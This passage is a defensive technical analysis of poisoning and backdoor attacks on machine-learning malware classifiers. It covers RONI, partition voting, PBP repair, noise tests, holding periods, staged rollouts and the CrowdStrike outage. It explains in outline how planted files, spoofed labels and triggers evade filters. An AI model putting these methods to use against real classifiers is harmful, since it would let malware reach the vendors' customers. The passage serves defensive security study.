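A vendor worried only about clean-label backdoors can avoid much of this loss by filtering just the files labelled benign. Correctly labelled new malware then goes straight into training. The filter instead holds back unusual harmless programs, so the classifier learns less about them and may flag more of them. To catch spoofed labels, however, the vendor has to filter the files labelled malicious, where the new malware is.

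### Rejecting files that make the model worse

A vendor can judge a file by its effect on the model instead of its appearance. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed this in 2008 after attacking SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns from the words in a user's email. In simplified form, SpamBayes gives each word the score

*N*_h × *s* / (*N*_h × *s* + *N*_s × *h*),

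where *s* and *h* are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails containing the word, and *N*_s and *N*_h are the total numbers of spam and legitimate emails.

The attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The user correctly marks it as spam, and the filter learns that those words are signs of spam. A project name that appears in five of 1,000 legitimate emails and none of 1,000 spam emails has a spam score of zero. After 20 dictionary emails, about 1% of the total, its score is 80%. The same thing happens to thousands of other words, so the filter starts blocking legitimate email, and the user may switch it off.

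The RONI (reject on negative impact) defence trains the filter with and without each new email and compares the results on a trusted set. If adding the email causes too many errors, RONI leaves it out of the training data. This works well against dictionary emails because each one damages thousands of word scores.

A backdoor does no such damage. Together, the 6,000 files that Severi and colleagues planted changed accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1 percentage points. On a trusted set of 10,000 files, that is fewer than ten additional errors from the whole attack, and far less than one per planted file. RONI would find the backdoor if the trusted set contained malware with the trigger, but the vendor does not know the trigger.

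RONI is also slow. If each training run takes one minute, testing 300,000 files one at a time takes 208 days. Testing them in groups of 300 takes about 17 hours, but each rejection then discards up to 299 good files. RONI is also more likely to reject new malware, because the trusted set consists of files the vendor already understands. Learning a new family may not improve the classifier's results on that set and could even cause a few errors.

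### Training on separate partitions

Partition voting limits the effect of planted files without trying to find them. The vendor assigns each file to one of, say, 1,000 partitions, using a number computed from the file's contents. It trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on every file they scan. Severi and colleagues describe an early, related method in which researchers trained "micro models" on small portions of network data and used the models' votes to clean the data.

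A planted file enters only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 900 models call a file malicious and 100 call it benign. Each changed vote takes one from the majority and adds one to the minority, which means the attacker has to change

(900 − 100) / 2 = 400

votes to produce a tie. With fewer than 400 planted files he cannot change the result, whatever trigger he uses.

With 6,000 planted files, the guarantee no longer applies. If the attacker spreads them evenly, each partition gets six. In a training set of 600,000 files, each partition has about 600, so the planted files make up 1% of every partition, the same share as in the whole set. They might not change the result, but nothing guarantees that they won't.

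The guarantee is weaker if the vendor requires a large majority of votes to flag a file. Suppose the product flags a file only when at least 950 models classify it as malicious, which keeps false positives low. Malware with 960 votes gets through if the attacker changes 11 of them.

A method that ignores small groups of planted files also has to ignore small groups of new malware. If 900 of 1,000 models call a new kind of malware benign, the vendor needs at least 400 correctly labelled samples of it to reach a tie, because each sample changes at most one vote.

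Each model also learns from only a thousandth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. Training need not take longer if the vendor trains the models in parallel, but running 1,000 models on every scanned file could be too slow for a customer's laptop. The vendor could instead keep the models in its laboratory and use their votes to check labels.

### Repairing a finished classifier

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, try to remove a backdoor after training, without knowing the trigger or finding the planted files. PBP stands for post-training backdoor purification. It works on neural networks with batch normalisation layers, which record the average and spread of the signals passing through them during training. A backdoored network's records include the signals from planted files. The method has two stages:

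1. The defender trains a new network from scratch on a small set of clean files. The network has to classify these files correctly and also reproduce the recorded averages and spreads of the backdoored network. The parameters that receive the largest corrections are treated as suspects.
2. The defender adds random noise to the original backdoored network and trains it further on the clean files. In alternate rounds, the suspect parameters move in the opposite direction from normal training, so that the network unlearns whatever they encode.

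The researchers tested PBP against the attack by Severi and colleagues using EMBER. They also tested it against Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects a single malware family, using Android apps. They set aside clean files equal to 10% of the training data for the repair.

| Data and share of planted files | Triggered malware missed, before → after | Accuracy on ordinary files, before → after |
|---|---|---|
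| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% → 17.8% | 99.0% → 96.6% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% → 17.6% | 99.0% → 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% → 3.8% | 98.5% → 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% → 13.3% | 98.6% → 96.9% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7% → 0.9% | 98.6% → 96.9% |

Ordinary further training on the same clean files left the attack's success rate on EMBER above 99%, so the reversal of suspect parameters matters. But the abstract's claim that PBP reduces attack success "from 100% to almost 0%" fits only some of the Android results. The EMBER results are also hard to interpret as removing a backdoor, because a clean model already missed up to 90% of the triggered malware. PBP made the network more likely to flag these files than it would have been without poisoning.

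The repaired network also flags more harmless software, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute its loss of accuracy to these additional false positives. Half of EMBER's test files are harmless, so if false positives account for the whole loss of 2.4 percentage points, the network wrongly flags almost another 5% of them. On the Android data, where 90% of the apps are harmless, the same calculation gives about 2%. After 20 more rounds of normal training, the network trained on data with 0.5% planted files recovered most of its accuracy, and 5.7% of triggered malware got through. It would still wrongly flag about four more harmless apps in every 1,000, which is far too many for a commercial product.

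The repair can work with much less data. On the Android apps, PBP remained effective with 983 clean files, or 1% of the training set, and with only about a tenth of the malware families. But the files have to be clean. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting them from public malware archives, which may bring back the problem of files from strangers. They leave the effect of poisoned repair data to future work.

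A vendor may not be able to tell which models need repair. MNTD, a detector trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models, scored 0.919 on conventional backdoors according to the PBP paper and 0.960 according to the 2025 slides by Nguyen and colleagues. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MNTD scored below 0.557 against Jigsaw Puzzle. A vendor worried about that kind of attack would have to repair every release and accept the additional false positives each time. A vendor whose classifier is an ensemble of decision trees cannot use PBP.

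### Telling a trigger from ordinary change

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) at Peraton Labs, an American research company, assume in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that an attacker has already poisoned the current model. The vendor wants to retrain on files that reflect concept drift but discard those with the trigger. Both kinds of file look unfamiliar, so a drift detector alone cannot separate them.

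Their method adds noise to a file and watches how the model's output changes. It replaces some of the file's most important feature values with values from randomly chosen files, repeats this many times and averages the model's raw score for "malicious". It then calculates

change = |average score with noise − original score| / |original score| × 100%.

If the noise destroys a trigger, the backdoor stops working and the score should change a lot. The score should change less for a file that is merely new, because it has no trigger.

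The clearest results come from neural networks trained to separate ordinary traffic from botnet traffic. The researchers planted a trigger in 5% of the harmless samples and left one application out of training each time to represent drift. When they left out Gmail and added noise in 100 positions, the average change was about 225% for samples with the trigger, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

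Across the eight poisoned models, a cutoff of 140% to 160% worked best. The average Gmail sample falls in that range, so a vendor using the cutoff could discard a considerable share of genuinely new traffic. Tinba, a type of botnet traffic, did not have this problem because its samples changed no more than familiar ones. Yudin and colleagues kept only models in which the backdoor worked more than 75% of the time.

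On Android apps, where planted files made up 2% of the training data, scores again changed most for files with the trigger and second most for malware from unfamiliar families. The researchers show this in a graph but do not give the share of files that a cutoff would classify correctly. The change in score is therefore a promising signal for malware, but its error rate as a filter is not yet known.

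Older tools performed poorly on new data. DUBIOUS, an earlier trigger detector, caught 96% of poisoned traffic samples but misclassified 32% of all samples, mostly by rejecting harmless ones. DUBIOUS's error rate was 72% when Gmail was new to the model. The drift detector CADE could not reliably separate Android apps with the trigger from drifting ones.

The noise test has to run the model many times on each file, 10,000 times at each noise level in the Android experiment. If a vendor's hardware can run the model a million times a second, screening a million files at one noise level takes just under three hours. The test also can't prevent the first poisoning, because it relies on a backdoor that the model has already learned.

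### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. Both attacks in the PBP experiments are older than PBP, so neither was designed to survive its repair. Yudin and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the noise test. Such an attacker might look for a trigger that still works after noise has replaced part of it.

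Label spoofing has proved hard to stop, even without special preparation by the attacker. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested six defences against their attack, which changes antivirus engines' verdicts on Windows programs. The poisoned models misclassified 92.08% of the chosen targets with no defence and 82.14% with the strongest one.

One recent result favours the defender, though it concerns images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on a network's tendency to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. The defence adds a separate branch to absorb whatever the network learns quickly, which keeps the backdoor out of the main branch. An attacker who knew this made the poisoned images slower to learn. The backdoor worked 99.99% of the time on an undefended network and never on a defended one. The defended network was also more accurate on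 clean images (94.49% against 88.23%).

It is unclear whether this method would work for malware classifiers. A network may learn ordinary harmless programs quickly too, and clean-label attackers often choose harmless files that resemble malware, which the network probably learns more slowly. The method also requires a neural network.

### What each check adds to the wait

Severi and colleagues, Lan and colleagues, and Yudin and colleagues report what their defences caught but not how long they took to run, and the main results for PBP also omit running time. The times in the table are therefore estimates based on the examples above, for a batch of 300,000 files unless stated otherwise.

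| Stage | Defence | Attack it addresses | Trusted data required | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Proof of origin | Altered copies of known programs; some clean-label backdoors | Developers' genuine signatures | A fraction of a second per file |
| Intake | Limit per source | Many planted files from one source | None, but the vendor must recognise linked accounts | Almost none, though new families may take longer to learn |
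| Intake | Second opinion on labels | Label spoofing | Reliable verdicts from a sandbox or analysts | About four days with 100 sandboxes |
| Before training | Isolation forest and cluster filters | Backdoors with conspicuous trigger values | A small clean set, and knowledge of which features to examine | Not reported by Severi and colleagues |
| Before training | Deep k-NN | Scattered wrong labels | None beyond mostly correct labels | Not reported by Lan and colleagues |
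| During training | RONI | Files that lower general accuracy | A labelled test set | 17 hours in groups of 300, if training takes a minute |
| During training | Partition voting | Up to a few hundred planted files | None | Little if models train in parallel, but every scan needs many models |
| After training | PBP | Backdoors in neural networks | Clean files equal to 1–10% of the training set | Not given in the main results |
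| After training | Noise test | Files that carry a trigger the model has already learned | Known clean files for setting the cutoff | Not reported by Yudin and colleagues; about three hours per noise level for a million files at a million model runs a second |

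## How long to check new data before retraining

Most checks on training data work better with more time, because sandboxes can finish analyzing queued files, antivirus companies can correct their verdicts, and analysts can inspect a larger sample. The holding period is the time a vendor keeps new data out of training while these checks run. During this period, customers rely on a model that has not been trained on the newest malware.

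### A simple model of the trade-off

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each day a batch is held for checking adds *a* file-days of exposure, and training on a completely unchecked batch would add an average of *B* file-days through poisoning. *B* is the chance that a batch contains a working backdoor multiplied by the damage the backdoor would do. If one batch in 50 contained a working backdoor, and each backdoor let through 50,000 file-days of malware, *B* would be 1,000.

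If the checks find poison at a steady rate, the expected loss after *h* days of holding is *B*e^(−*h*/τ). The constant τ measures how slow the checks are, and after τ days 37% of the expected loss remains. The total cost is

*C*(*h*) = *a* × *h* + *B*e^(−*h*/τ).

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it removes more poisoning loss than it adds exposure. The two balance when *a* = (*B*/τ)e^(−*h*/τ), so the best holding period is

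*h*\* = τ × ln(*B* / (*a*τ)).

If *B* is no larger than *a*τ, waiting costs more than it saves from the start, and the best holding period is zero.

With *B* = 1,000, τ = 3 and *a* = 100, the vendor should hold its data for about 3.6 days. If it can block most new malware with faster methods, so that *a* falls to 20, the best holding period rises to about 8.4 days.

| Holding period | Expected poisoning loss | Total cost, *a* = 100 | Total cost, *a* = 20 |
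|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 day | 717 | 817 | 737 |
| 3.6 days | 301 | 661 | 373 |
| 7 days | 97 | 797 | 237 |
| 8.4 days | 61 | 901 | 229 |
| 14 days | 9 | 1,409 | 289 |

The exact holding period matters little. With *a* = 100, any period from two to five days costs at most 8% more than the best one.

Slower checks do not always justify a longer wait. With the same *a* = 100 and *B* = 1,000, the best wait is 2.3 days if τ is one day, 3.6 if τ is three and 3.1 if τ is six. If τ is ten days, the best wait is zero, because the checks find too little to be worth the delay.

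The formula also assumes that the checks would eventually find all the poison. They may never find some clean-label backdoors, since the filters that Severi and colleagues tested did little better than chance against triggers copied from real software. If half of *B* came from such backdoors, waiting would not reduce that half, so only the other 500 would count in the formula and the best holding period would fall to 1.5 days.

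### Which quantities a vendor can estimate

A vendor can measure *a* fairly well. It trains a candidate model on the newest data, runs it beside the current model on later files, and counts the malware that only the candidate catches, leaving out whatever its other defences already block. The vendor has to wait for reliable labels before it can count, and *a* changes over time. On BODMAS, a model that wasn't retrained missed about 5% of malware at first and about 17% a year later, so a vendor that measured *a* soon after retraining would underestimate how much extra malware it would miss during a long delay.

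Engineers can estimate τ by planting harmless poisoned test samples in a copy of their incoming data and timing how long their checks take to find the samples. The estimate applies only to attacks the engineers thought of.

*B* is much harder to estimate. Past incidents give some idea of how much harm a wave of false positives does, though someone has to decide how many file-days a blocked payroll program should count as. The chance of an attack is almost unknown, because nobody has confirmed a case of a poisoned malware classifier in commercial use and a victim might not notice the poisoning.

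This uncertainty has a large effect on the answer. With τ = 3, multiplying *B* by ten adds 6.9 days to the best holding period. With *a* still at 100, a vendor that believes *B* is 100 should not hold its data, while one that believes *B* is 10,000 should hold its data for 10.5 days.

### Answering a new threat without retraining

A vendor can reduce *a* without settling that disagreement. It can respond to a new threat within hours by blocking the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents), writing a signature for a group of related files, or returning a "malicious" verdict from its cloud service. If one of these measures is wrong, it affects only the files it matches, and the vendor can withdraw it more easily than engineers can remove a single learned error from a trained classifier.

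The security company CrowdStrike separates fast and slow updates in this way. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), its machine learning models reach customers only in new releases of its sensor, the program installed on each computer. CrowdStrike tests each release automatically and manually, then sends it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between releases, the company sends "Rapid Response Content" from the cloud, which consists of rules that match patterns of behaviour and does not change the sensor's code.

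Microsoft has a similar arrangement for Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organisations. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes monthly software and driver updates that follow weeks of testing, and security intelligence updates that supplement the product's machine learning models and can go out several times a day. Microsoft says it can mitigate problems with the security intelligence updates through the cloud in minutes.

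These documents are good evidence that large vendors separate fast responses from slower software releases. They are weaker evidence about training, because neither includes a retraining schedule or a holding period for new data. CrowdStrike may train on last week's telemetry and then spend a month testing the sensor. That testing would protect customers from crashes but not from planted files.

Elastic, another security company, has automated its fast response to one type of attack. Windows requires low-level drivers to carry a digital signature, so attackers install a genuine signed driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to disable the security software. Elastic Security Labs' *What's new in Elastic Defend* explains that Elastic monitors VirusTotal, Microsoft's blocklist and a community catalogue of vulnerable drivers. It automatically generates a rule for each newly listed driver and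 deploys the rule at once, without waiting for a product release. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) reports that the process began in 2023 with 65 rules.

Elastic hurries because attackers learn about a vulnerable driver on the day it becomes public. But its process turns outside reports into blocks automatically, much as Microsoft's signature system did in 2013. Someone who got a harmless driver listed as vulnerable might be able to have it blocked on customers' machines. Elastic publishes every rule, so outsiders can see which source led to it, and a wrong rule would be far easier to find and remove than a wrong association in a classifier.

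Vendors are still looking for ways to deliver updates faster. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft is separating updates for one Defender component from the monthly Windows updates. The component, called endpoint detection and response, watches a computer for signs of an intrusion. The change began with Windows 10 in late May 2026, and Microsoft expected to finish it by the autumn.

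### Where quick measures fail

A hash block fails as soon as the attacker changes one byte. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) notes that signatures give stable verdicts on malware a vendor has already seen but can fail after slight modifications. It therefore describes machine learning as essential for catching variants.

Hash blocks do little against malware that changes in every copy. According to Microsoft, 96% of malware was seen only once. If a vendor's only quick measure were hash blocking, and only the other 4% of its malicious files ever reappeared, *a* would fall at most from 100 to 96, and the best holding period would rise only from 3.6 to 3.7 days.

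Elastic's drivers are a much easier case because an attacker can't change a signed driver's code without invalidating the signature that Windows requires. The rules still cover only drivers that somebody has reported, but according to Help Net Security, another layer of the product flags any driver the first time it appears in a customer's environment.

To reduce *a* substantially for ordinary malware, a vendor needs broader measures, such as rules about behaviour that many variants share. Broader rules also block more legitimate software by mistake, as automatic signatures did when they quarantined printer software in 2013. A quick measure can therefore allow more time for retraining only if it is broad enough to catch the next variant and narrow enough to be safe without long testing, and many measures will not meet both conditions.

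### Trial runs and staged release

A vendor can run a newly trained model beside the old one for a while. Both models score the same files, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. Engineers then review the files on which the models disagree, starting with those found on many computers. A large vendor could have tens of thousands of these files a month. Most would probably be rare, and the few dozen most widespread would show whether the new model was about to block popular software.

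The next precaution is a staged rollout, in which the vendor releases the model to a small group of devices and gradually enlarges the group. Microsoft sends monthly Defender updates to beta channel subscribers, then to preview channel subscribers, and then to a growing share of everyone else, from 10% to 100%. Before the rollout, it tests updates on millions of internal devices and monitors false positives and other signs of trouble.

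Suppose a share *p* of computers has a program that the new model wrongly flags. The chance that a first group of *n* computers contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A group of 10,000 computers is almost certain to reveal the error if the program is on one computer in 1,000. The chance is about 1% for a small company's accounting program found on one computer in a million. Staging therefore protects well against a mass false positive but poorly against a label-spoofing attack on an obscure program.

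A staged rollout cannot catch a dormant backdoor. No malware with the trigger exists on customers' machines during the rollout, so *p* is zero however large the first group is. The attacker can install the product himself, wait for the new model to arrive, and only then release his malware. A trial run of the new model beside the old one fails for the same reason.

Staging also delays protection. Suppose a vendor releases a model to 1% of devices immediately, 10% after one day, 50% after two and all of them after three. The average device then waits about 2.4 days, which is two thirds of the best holding period in the first example and adds to exposure in the same way. A vendor can save time by checking the data and testing the model at the same time. It trains a candidate on the unchecked data, runs it silently beside the old model while the checks continue, and releases it only if they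 find nothing. Otherwise, the vendor has wasted a training run but has not put customers at risk.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty content update that crashed Windows computers. The outage shows what can happen when a vendor releases a security update to everyone at once, though it was not a case of data poisoning. CrowdStrike's account involves no attacker, and the faulty content was separate from the company's machine learning models.

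Computers could receive the update for 78 minutes, from 04:09 UTC until CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. It affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to the Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new template for detecting attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value in the last field, because the sensor then didn't need to read it. All 12 automated test cases used such rules, and the first rules the company released, in March and April, also accepted any value there.

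One of the two rules released on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that validated rules assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of its inputs, and began testing every new rule instead of only its template. It also began deploying these rules in stages, which it says limits the damage from crashes, performance problems and sudden rises in false positives. If the first stage had contained 1% of the computers that were hit, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone stopped the update, instead of 8.5 million.

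The same incident also shows that staging can miss a fault that nothing has triggered yet. The mismatch had reached customers on 28 February in a sensor release that went through CrowdStrike's staged process. It caused no crash for 142 days because no rule used the 21st field. A backdoor in a classifier would stay inactive in much the same way, except that the attacker would choose when to activate it and the computers would keep running normally afterwards.

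Fast responses can also fail, as CrowdStrike's fast channel did. Speed was only part of the problem, since more varied tests would have caught the error in March. But even fast responses need a small trial group, if only for minutes or hours. Microsoft's documents describe this step for its daily intelligence updates, which go to internal devices first and change nothing in the kernel.

### Microsoft's requirements for other vendors

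In September 2024 Microsoft met security vendors and government officials to discuss how to prevent another such outage. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that they discussed sharing data, tools and documented procedures for safe rollouts.

By June 2025, Microsoft required members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus vendors, to release product updates in stages, monitor them for harm, and test their incident response plans (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). CrowdStrike said in the same announcement that it had met all the new standards.

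David Weston, the Microsoft executive in charge of operating system security, says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a vendor that cannot meet these requirements cannot be a partner and loses access to the associated systems. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, he says that dozens of vendors have complied and others are taking longer.

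Outsiders cannot easily check what compliance involves. Microsoft's public membership criteria require a non-disclosure agreement and a yearly certificate from an independent testing laboratory, but do not specify how many stages a rollout needs or how long each must last. A vendor could presumably satisfy a rule about gradual release with stages lasting an hour or a week.

*Microsoft AMDR*, which the security vendor WatchGuard wrote to demonstrate its compliance, gives more detail. WatchGuard moves updates through internal testing, a staging channel with pilot customers, and a "Friends & Family" channel before general release. Its installer restores the previous version if an upgrade fails, and staff can pause a rollout if the telemetry looks abnormal. The company also keeps full records of source code, software dependencies and build tools. The document does not cover training data or trial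 runs of a new model alongside the old one, so a vendor could follow all of it and still be unable to say which files its classifier was trained on.

Microsoft has also made crashes less likely by letting security products work outside the kernel. It announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that its Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. CrowdStrike and other companies helped develop it, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*.

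The platform is available, but antivirus products will not all abandon their kernel drivers immediately, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, which reports a timetable covering eight vendors. The platform's first version covers files, processes, the Windows registry and the system that manages Windows objects, and includes ways to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes problems at startup. But a product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply wrong rules, and a poisoned classifier would give the same wrong verdicts wherever it ran.

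### Rolling back, and keeping training snapshots

If a new model performs badly, the vendor can return customers to the previous one. This works well for false positives noticed within days of a release, but less well for a crash, because a computer that cannot start cannot download a correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows sensors to be online again. Rolling back a backdoored model also does not remove malware that the model has already failed to block.

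Vendors also need to know how far to roll back. In the 2012 case that Kaspersky reported, doctored files arrived for several months before they caused visible errors. A vendor in that position might find its last clean model was half a year old, and restoring it would expose customers to the malware that only the later models could detect.

Training snapshots allow a better repair. A snapshot records which files went into each model, with their feature values, labels, sources and dates of arrival. If analysts discover planted files, they can identify every model trained on them, remove the files and retrain on the rest. Analysts also need to record which labels came from an earlier model, since a poisoned model's mistakes may have entered later training data as pseudo-labels.

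Storage is not a serious obstacle. BODMAS describes each file with 2,381 numbers. At four bytes per number, the features of 100 million files take up just under a terabyte, and later snapshots need to record only changes. The original files take up much more space, but the vendor needs them to extract different features or rerun them in a sandbox later.

A snapshot lets a vendor release a model before finishing every check and still correct a mistake cleanly, although it does not help find the planted files. In the model above, a snapshot reduces *B*, because a backdoor that the vendor can trace and remove within a week does less damage than one that survives several retrainings.

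### Updates that lose earlier detections

Retraining can make customers less safe even when all the data are honest. A new model may detect more malware overall and still miss some files that its predecessor caught. Ghiani and colleagues call this security regression and measure it as

lost detections = malicious files the old model caught and the new one misses / all malicious files tested.

Suppose an update gains 500 detections and loses 300 on a test set of 10,000 malicious files. The detection rate rises by two percentage points, but an attacker can now reuse any of the 300 files that the classifier no longer detects.

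The researchers grouped Android apps into three-month periods and updated a small neural network after each one. They compared each model with the one before it on test files from the current and earlier periods. The ELSA collection contained 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the TESSERACT collection covered 2014 to 2018. The table shows average percentages of malware.

| Update method | ELSA, lost | ELSA, detected | TESSERACT, lost | TESSERACT, detected |
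|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all data so far | 1.2 | 87.1 | 0.5 | 92.3 |
| Train on new data only | 3.2 | 84.0 | 2.9 | 84.9 |
| New data only, with a penalty for changed verdicts | 1.1 | 83.7 | 1.8 | 81.3 |

The paper's headline figure is that classifiers stop detecting up to 3–6% of malware after updates. The upper end comes from a simple linear model, and a larger network that reads program instructions lost 7.1%. These are research models tested on collections of a few thousand malicious apps or somewhat more, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial product. The difference between the first two rows is more informative. Updating with only recent files is quicker than updating with all files, but it loses roughly three to five times as many earlier detections. It also gives planted files a larger share of the training data.

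The penalty in the last row discourages the new model from differing from the old model's output on any training file, and gives 1.5 times as much weight to files the old model classified correctly. It cut lost detections by about two thirds on ELSA and two fifths on TESSERACT, but overall detection on TESSERACT fell by more than three percentage points.

A penalty for changing the old model's outputs may help a backdoor survive the update if the old model already has one, but may weaken newly planted poison if the old model is clean. Ghiani and colleagues did not test either possibility.

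Before release, a vendor can run the old and new models on its archive of known malware to find files that only the old one detects. It can then add signatures for those files, which do not change when the model does. Variants of the files may still get through. Each update brings these losses however long new data is held, which is a reason to retrain less often when quick measures are working well enough.

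### Could a detector go a year without retraining?

Saul and colleagues built Trident, a detector that combines decision trees, a language model and rules about behaviour. It kept its accuracy on BODMAS for a year without retraining. On average, it detected 96.4% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless files. Decision trees retrained every month detected 95.8% and wrongly flagged 0.08%.

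If this held in practice, vendors would face much less pressure to trade caution for speed. A vendor would need one clean training set a year instead of twelve, and could spend weeks checking it while the previous detector remained in service. An attacker who missed one year's data collection would have to wait for the next.

The rules account for much of the stability. The language model wrote 13,998 of them from 4,307 malicious files, and 8,648 passed the researchers' tests. The researchers then grouped similar rules. The rules classify a file as malicious if it matches more than six groups, benign if it matches none, and uncertain otherwise. When the rules and the decision trees disagree, the language model classifies the file itself, using the sandbox report.

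The language model would have been a poor detector on its own, because it flagged 8.8% of harmless files in a test. In one case it marked a legitimate program as suspicious for changing internet proxy settings. The corresponding rule flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless files, so the researchers discarded the rule.

This safeguard may give attackers a new way to poison the system. One match was enough to discard a rule, so an attacker could write a harmless program that performs the same actions as his malware. If he got it into the set of 7,006, every rule that matched those actions would be discarded. A vendor could tolerate a few matches before discarding a rule, but that would produce more false positives. A vendor would also have to trust the data another company used to train a language model. The researchers did not test poisoning.

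Even a detector that is never retrained can change if it relies on another company's language model. Google withdrew access to the version of Gemini used in the study while the researchers were still testing it on 2026 malware, so they had to switch to a newer one. A vendor that rents its language model may have to retest the whole system when the supplier withdraws a version.

Trident is also too slow and makes too many mistakes to replace an ordinary classifier. It has to wait for a sandbox report on every file. A false positive rate of 0.03% would produce about 206,000 false alarms on one vendor's monthly telemetry, which covers 686.5 million files, nearly all harmless. Attackers in 2019 and 2020 were also not trying to evade its rules, so accuracy that held for a year on their files might not hold that long against attackers who try. The evidence supports using such a detector in the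 laboratory, where it could catch some of what an ageing classifier misses and reduce *a*, but it does not yet support going a year without retraining the classifier.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

A vendor that favours speed can argue that it knows new malware is reaching its customers today, while the poisoning of malware classifiers has been shown only in the laboratory. Quick measures do little against files that change in every copy. A few more days of checking may not reveal the most worrying backdoors, which use correctly labelled files and ordinary feature values. On this view, waiting is certain to do harm, and it often fails to prevent a loss that is only speculative. If *a* is 100, τ is three days and the detectable part of *B* is only 100, the vendor should retrain at once.

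A more cautious vendor can reply that most classifiers lose accuracy over months, not days, and that other layers of the product catch some of the malware the old model misses, so a few days' delay does little harm. A backdoor could do great damage before anyone noticed it, so the lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring. Hurried updates can also make a classifier miss malware it used to detect, even without an attacker. If *a* is 20, τ is three days and the detectable part of *B* is 10,000, the vendor should wait about 15 days.

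The two vendors agree about τ here and differ on two numbers. They can settle the first, *a*, by running a candidate model beside the current one and counting what only the candidate catches. No comparable experiment measures *B*, but a vendor can work out what its own policy implies. Holding data for *h* days is the best choice only if

*B* = *a*τe^(*h*/τ).

With τ = 3 and *a* = 100, a one-week hold makes sense if *B* is about 3,100. If a backdoor would do 50,000 file-days of damage, a vendor that holds data for a week is acting as though the checks could prevent one backdoor in about every 16 batches, or one every 16 months with monthly retraining. With *a* = 20, the same hold implies one in about every 81 batches, or one in nearly seven years. Security staff who cannot estimate *B* may still be able to judge which of these rates is believable.
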